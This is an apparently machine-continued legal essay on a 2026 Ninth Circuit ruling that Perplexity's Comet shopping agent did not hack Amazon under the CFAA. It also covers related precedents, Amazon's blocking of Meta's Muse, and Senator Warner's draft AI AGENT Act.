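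The court began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. That word covers people and organisations but not software. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Either the user or Perplexity must therefore have accessed Amazon, and the court decided it was the user, whose computer communicated with Amazon's servers. In the court's view, Perplexity did not enter those servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

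The court was also concerned that ordinary shoppers could face criminal charges if using an AI agent against a website's wishes counted as hacking. It applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. It rejected the California claim as well, although that law also covers a person who causes access. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's statement that the two claims "rise and fall together".

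To show harm, Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. The judges found this argument weak and abstract, and they did not find Amazon's cybersecurity concerns persuasive either.

Calling the assistant a tool does not settle who was using it. Amazon pressed this point on 18 August, when it asked for a rehearing before 11 judges. It argued that when a user says only "order paper towels", Perplexity's software, not the user, chooses to visit Amazon, then presents the user's stored credentials and clicks through the account.

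This is a good objection. If someone sends a human assistant out for paper towels without naming a shop, the assistant has permission to choose one, but the assistant is still the person who enters it. The objection has less force when the user names Amazon and approves the order. The two companies also described the login differently. Perplexity told the court that users log in through the normal process with no automated shortcuts. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's description unless "stored credentials" means the session that a browser keeps open after a login.

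Amazon also complained that the panel had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). The court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### How the court distinguished *Power Ventures*

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) was the most difficult precedent for Perplexity. Power ran a website for managing several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA. It compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can bar that person from the building even though the friend gave permission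 to open the box.

Judge Chesney's reasoning in March was much the same. The appeals court distinguished the 2016 decision, noting that it mainly concerned authorisation and had assumed that Power accessed Facebook. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook directly, whereas Perplexity's instructions went to the user's computer first.

The court found a closer parallel in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 case about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The judge in that case decided that the extension's maker had not accessed Facebook's servers. Comet's assistant does much more, since it clicks and fills shopping baskets, but in both cases neither software maker's own servers contacted the website.

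The 2016 comparison to a bank barring a man with a shotgun therefore still applies when an AI company's own servers log in to a customer's account. If they do so after the service has told the company to stop, the company may well be liable. This could affect Muse and Dots, which contact shopping sites from their makers' clouds rather than from the user's home. Meta could argue that the user controls the cloud machine, but Cooley warns developers that AI agents carry more legal risk if they don't relay their traffic through the user's computer.

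Two AI agents could thus buy the same kettle with the same permission, and only one of their makers might face a hacking claim. This makes little sense as policy, because Amazon can't tell from the browser's location whether the customer wanted the kettle or whether the agent is safe.

The ruling is also preliminary. The judges were deciding whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, so a trial could still produce a different result. They noted that a company might be liable if its AI agent had more autonomy or the company controlled it more closely. They left open other kinds of claim, including claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

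### Kerr's test for shared passwords

Orin Kerr, a law professor, proposed a different test for borrowed logins in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016). Under it, a helper who uses someone else's password is authorised only while acting as the account holder's agent, in the legal sense of a person who acts for another. L would probably have passed when she used Mrs G's Lloyds app to move the proceeds of Mrs G's house into savings, because she was acting for Mrs G. She would have failed if she had used the login to pay her own rent.

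The test works fairly well for AI companies too. Perplexity would be acting for the user when its software bought the kettle, but for itself if it also copied the user's past orders into a marketing database. The user's permission to shop would not cover that copying. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, a court might never ask whom the copying served. If the data reached Perplexity through the user's browser, Perplexity could say, as it did about the screenshots, that it had not accessed Amazon.

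Kerr's test therefore gives users more protection against an AI company with interests of its own, but it is harder to apply because one action can serve two purposes. If the assistant buys a suitable kettle but picks the brand that pays Perplexity a commission, a court would have to decide whether the assistant was still acting for the user.

Kerr's test also differs from the Ninth Circuit's ruling in treating the AI agent as a separate party whose conduct matters. The ruling treats the agent as part of how the customer uses the account, so Amazon legally has one visitor, the customer. A service can name a delegate, limit what they do and remove them, but it has no reason to set up a login for a customer's tool.

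The ruling may discourage AI companies from asking for a separate login. Perplexity's defence depends on working through the user's browser. If it had connected from its own servers with its own credentials, it would have looked more like Power. A separate login carries little legal risk when the service has agreed to it, but a company that expects a refusal has good reason to keep using the customer's session.

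### Refusing through contracts and technical blocks

In a footnote, the court added that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Those terms bind Amazon's customers, but Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity isn't a party to them. The simplest way to enforce such terms is to act against the customer. Resy, for example, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. A shop will be reluctant to do this often because it would lose sales.

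Amazon needs another legal theory to hold Perplexity liable. Ropes & Gray mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, such as their servers. It also describes how LinkedIn beat hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn members' public profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law in 2022, but the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Perplexity is in a better position than hiQ if it never agreed to Amazon's terms.

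In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the possibility that if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, the customer is also the one breaking the hacking law. The risk is probably small for someone who opens their own account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorisation by obtaining information they are entitled to see, even if their purpose is improper. A ban on AI agents concerns the method rather than the purpose, so the decision doesn't quite settle the point. Goldman is more worried about contracts, because if every website writes its own rules on AI agents, people will break some of them without knowing.

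Amazon has since turned to contracts and blocking. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse from its store, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse there saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law.

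The amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers contradicted. If the statement was about how Comet's traffic reaches Amazon, the accusation could be serious for Perplexity, because the August ruling depended on that fact.

Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would access its store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta does store them, though it hides them from the AI model. Amazon also objects that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its pages and shows people products chosen without regard to their shopping history, though some customers might prefer that.

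Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is loose, because a delivery app sends the restaurant orders from its own customers, while Muse signs in as an existing Amazon customer. Muse is more like a friend whom a shopper sends to the store with their loyalty card. But a store can turn the friend away too. Amazon needs no approved ground to refuse Muse, whereas a bank in many US states needs one to refuse a notarised power of attorney.

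### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would require the largest platforms to accept many AI agents. He set out its terms in a June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026). On 21 July, his office announced that he was introducing the bill (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The provisions described here are from the June draft.

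The duties apply to consumer platforms that have had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms can be in retail, social media, communications, personal finance or AI. Amazon would almost certainly qualify, and a few of the largest banks might. A hospital's patient portal or a local credit union would not, so the bill would not help many people who now share passwords to care for a relative.

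Users of these platforms would have the right to appoint one or more AI agents as authorised representatives, and the platforms would have to build interfaces for those agents. The draft calls such software a "custodial user agent" and requires that the user's permission be documented, limited in scope and revocable. An agent could manage the user's purchases, posts, online interactions and account settings on the same terms as the user, but could never have more access than the user.

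Several of the draft's terms resemble existing schemes for people:

| | June draft of the AI AGENT Act | Closest human scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using a platform's interface | The IRS's register of representatives and designees |
| Revocation | The FTC creates an easy method that also promptly notifies the platform | Tax Pro Account, which updates the IRS register at once when a representative withdraws |
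| Records | The agent records its actions in real time and shows the user on request | A US attorney's duty to keep records and produce them within 30 days |
| Re-delegation to another company or its AI system | Only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission | The American model law on powers of attorney, which also requires an express grant |
| Standard of care | That of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position | The duty of care in agency law |

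The right covers account settings, which makes it broader than Gmail's delegation. The draft does not list any actions that an AI agent may never take. The FTC could set narrower limits for settings where privacy, money or personal safety is at stake, and passwords and recovery addresses would be a sensible place to start.

A provider can begin registration with a self-attestation, and the FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the application. It is unclear whether the AI agent can work in the meantime. A person who runs an AI agent only for themselves also counts as a provider. Heinemeier Hansson, who gave his OpenClaw agent its own email address, would therefore have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use Amazon's interface. This seems excessive for a hobbyist, although self-attestation might reduce registration to filling in a short form.

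### When a platform could still say no

Under the draft, a platform could refuse an AI agent if the agent's provider had not registered, the user had withdrawn consent, or the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity. It could also set privacy and security standards and refuse agents that failed them, if the standards were reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or to user data. The platform would have to file its standards with the FTC, which would publish them.

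A platform that refused an AI agent under these standards would have to report its reasons to the FTC and explain them to the provider. The provider would get time, tentatively 14 days, to fix the problem. The platform could keep the agent out until it met the standards. The provider could also appeal, and the FTC could order access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's own evidence did not support it.

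Suppose Meta registered Muse and Amazon still wanted to keep it out. Amazon could probably insist that Muse identify itself, because Amazon needs to distinguish automated traffic to stop fraud. It could also require Meta to protect stored passwords in a particular way. Amazon's complaint that Muse skips the personalised parts of the store would be a poor reason to refuse it, since skipping them threatens neither the platform nor anyone's data. If Amazon gave its own shopping assistant an advantageous interface, it would have to offer competing AI agents an equivalent one.

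Amazon could charge for heavy use, but the fee would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. A provider could ask the FTC to review the fee. Amazon would no doubt want to count the advertising revenue it loses because AI agents ignore ads. The draft refers to the cost of providing access, which suggests servers and security staff rather than lost revenue, but it could be clearer given how much money is at stake.

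The draft's main weakness is that it gives users little recourse after a single mistake. It places the duties of care, loyalty and record-keeping on the AI agent itself, which is software and cannot pay a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to make sure its agents comply, but the draft attributes violations to the provider only when they form a pattern. One agent buying $31 of eggs against a user's instructions would not be a pattern. The user could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give users a right to sue.

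The draft bill also leaves open who pays for losses caused by an AI agent. It tells several agencies to form a working group on the harm that fraud, misuse and mistakes by AI agents cause to businesses and the government. It doesn't mention harm to consumers, which is odd in a bill meant to benefit them. By contrast, a representative payee who misuses someone's Social Security benefits has to repay the money.

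Relying on the AI agent to keep the records is also a problem, as Operator's wrong total for Fowler's eggs suggests. The draft asks the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for auditable records, which could include a matching record at the shop. Users may also tell the AI agent to delete its records, which protects their privacy but means they can't use those records in a later dispute.

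The bill also might not stop AI agents from using customers' own sessions. Its registration rule covers agents that use the new interfaces, and it does not expressly forbid an agent from working through an ordinary browser, as Comet does. A company that disliked the FTC's rules could keep its agent in the browser and rely on the August ruling if a platform accused it of hacking, though the platform could still try to block the agent. Most companies would probably register if the interfaces worked well, because an agent with approved access wouldn't have to get past bot checks or put its users' accounts at risk.
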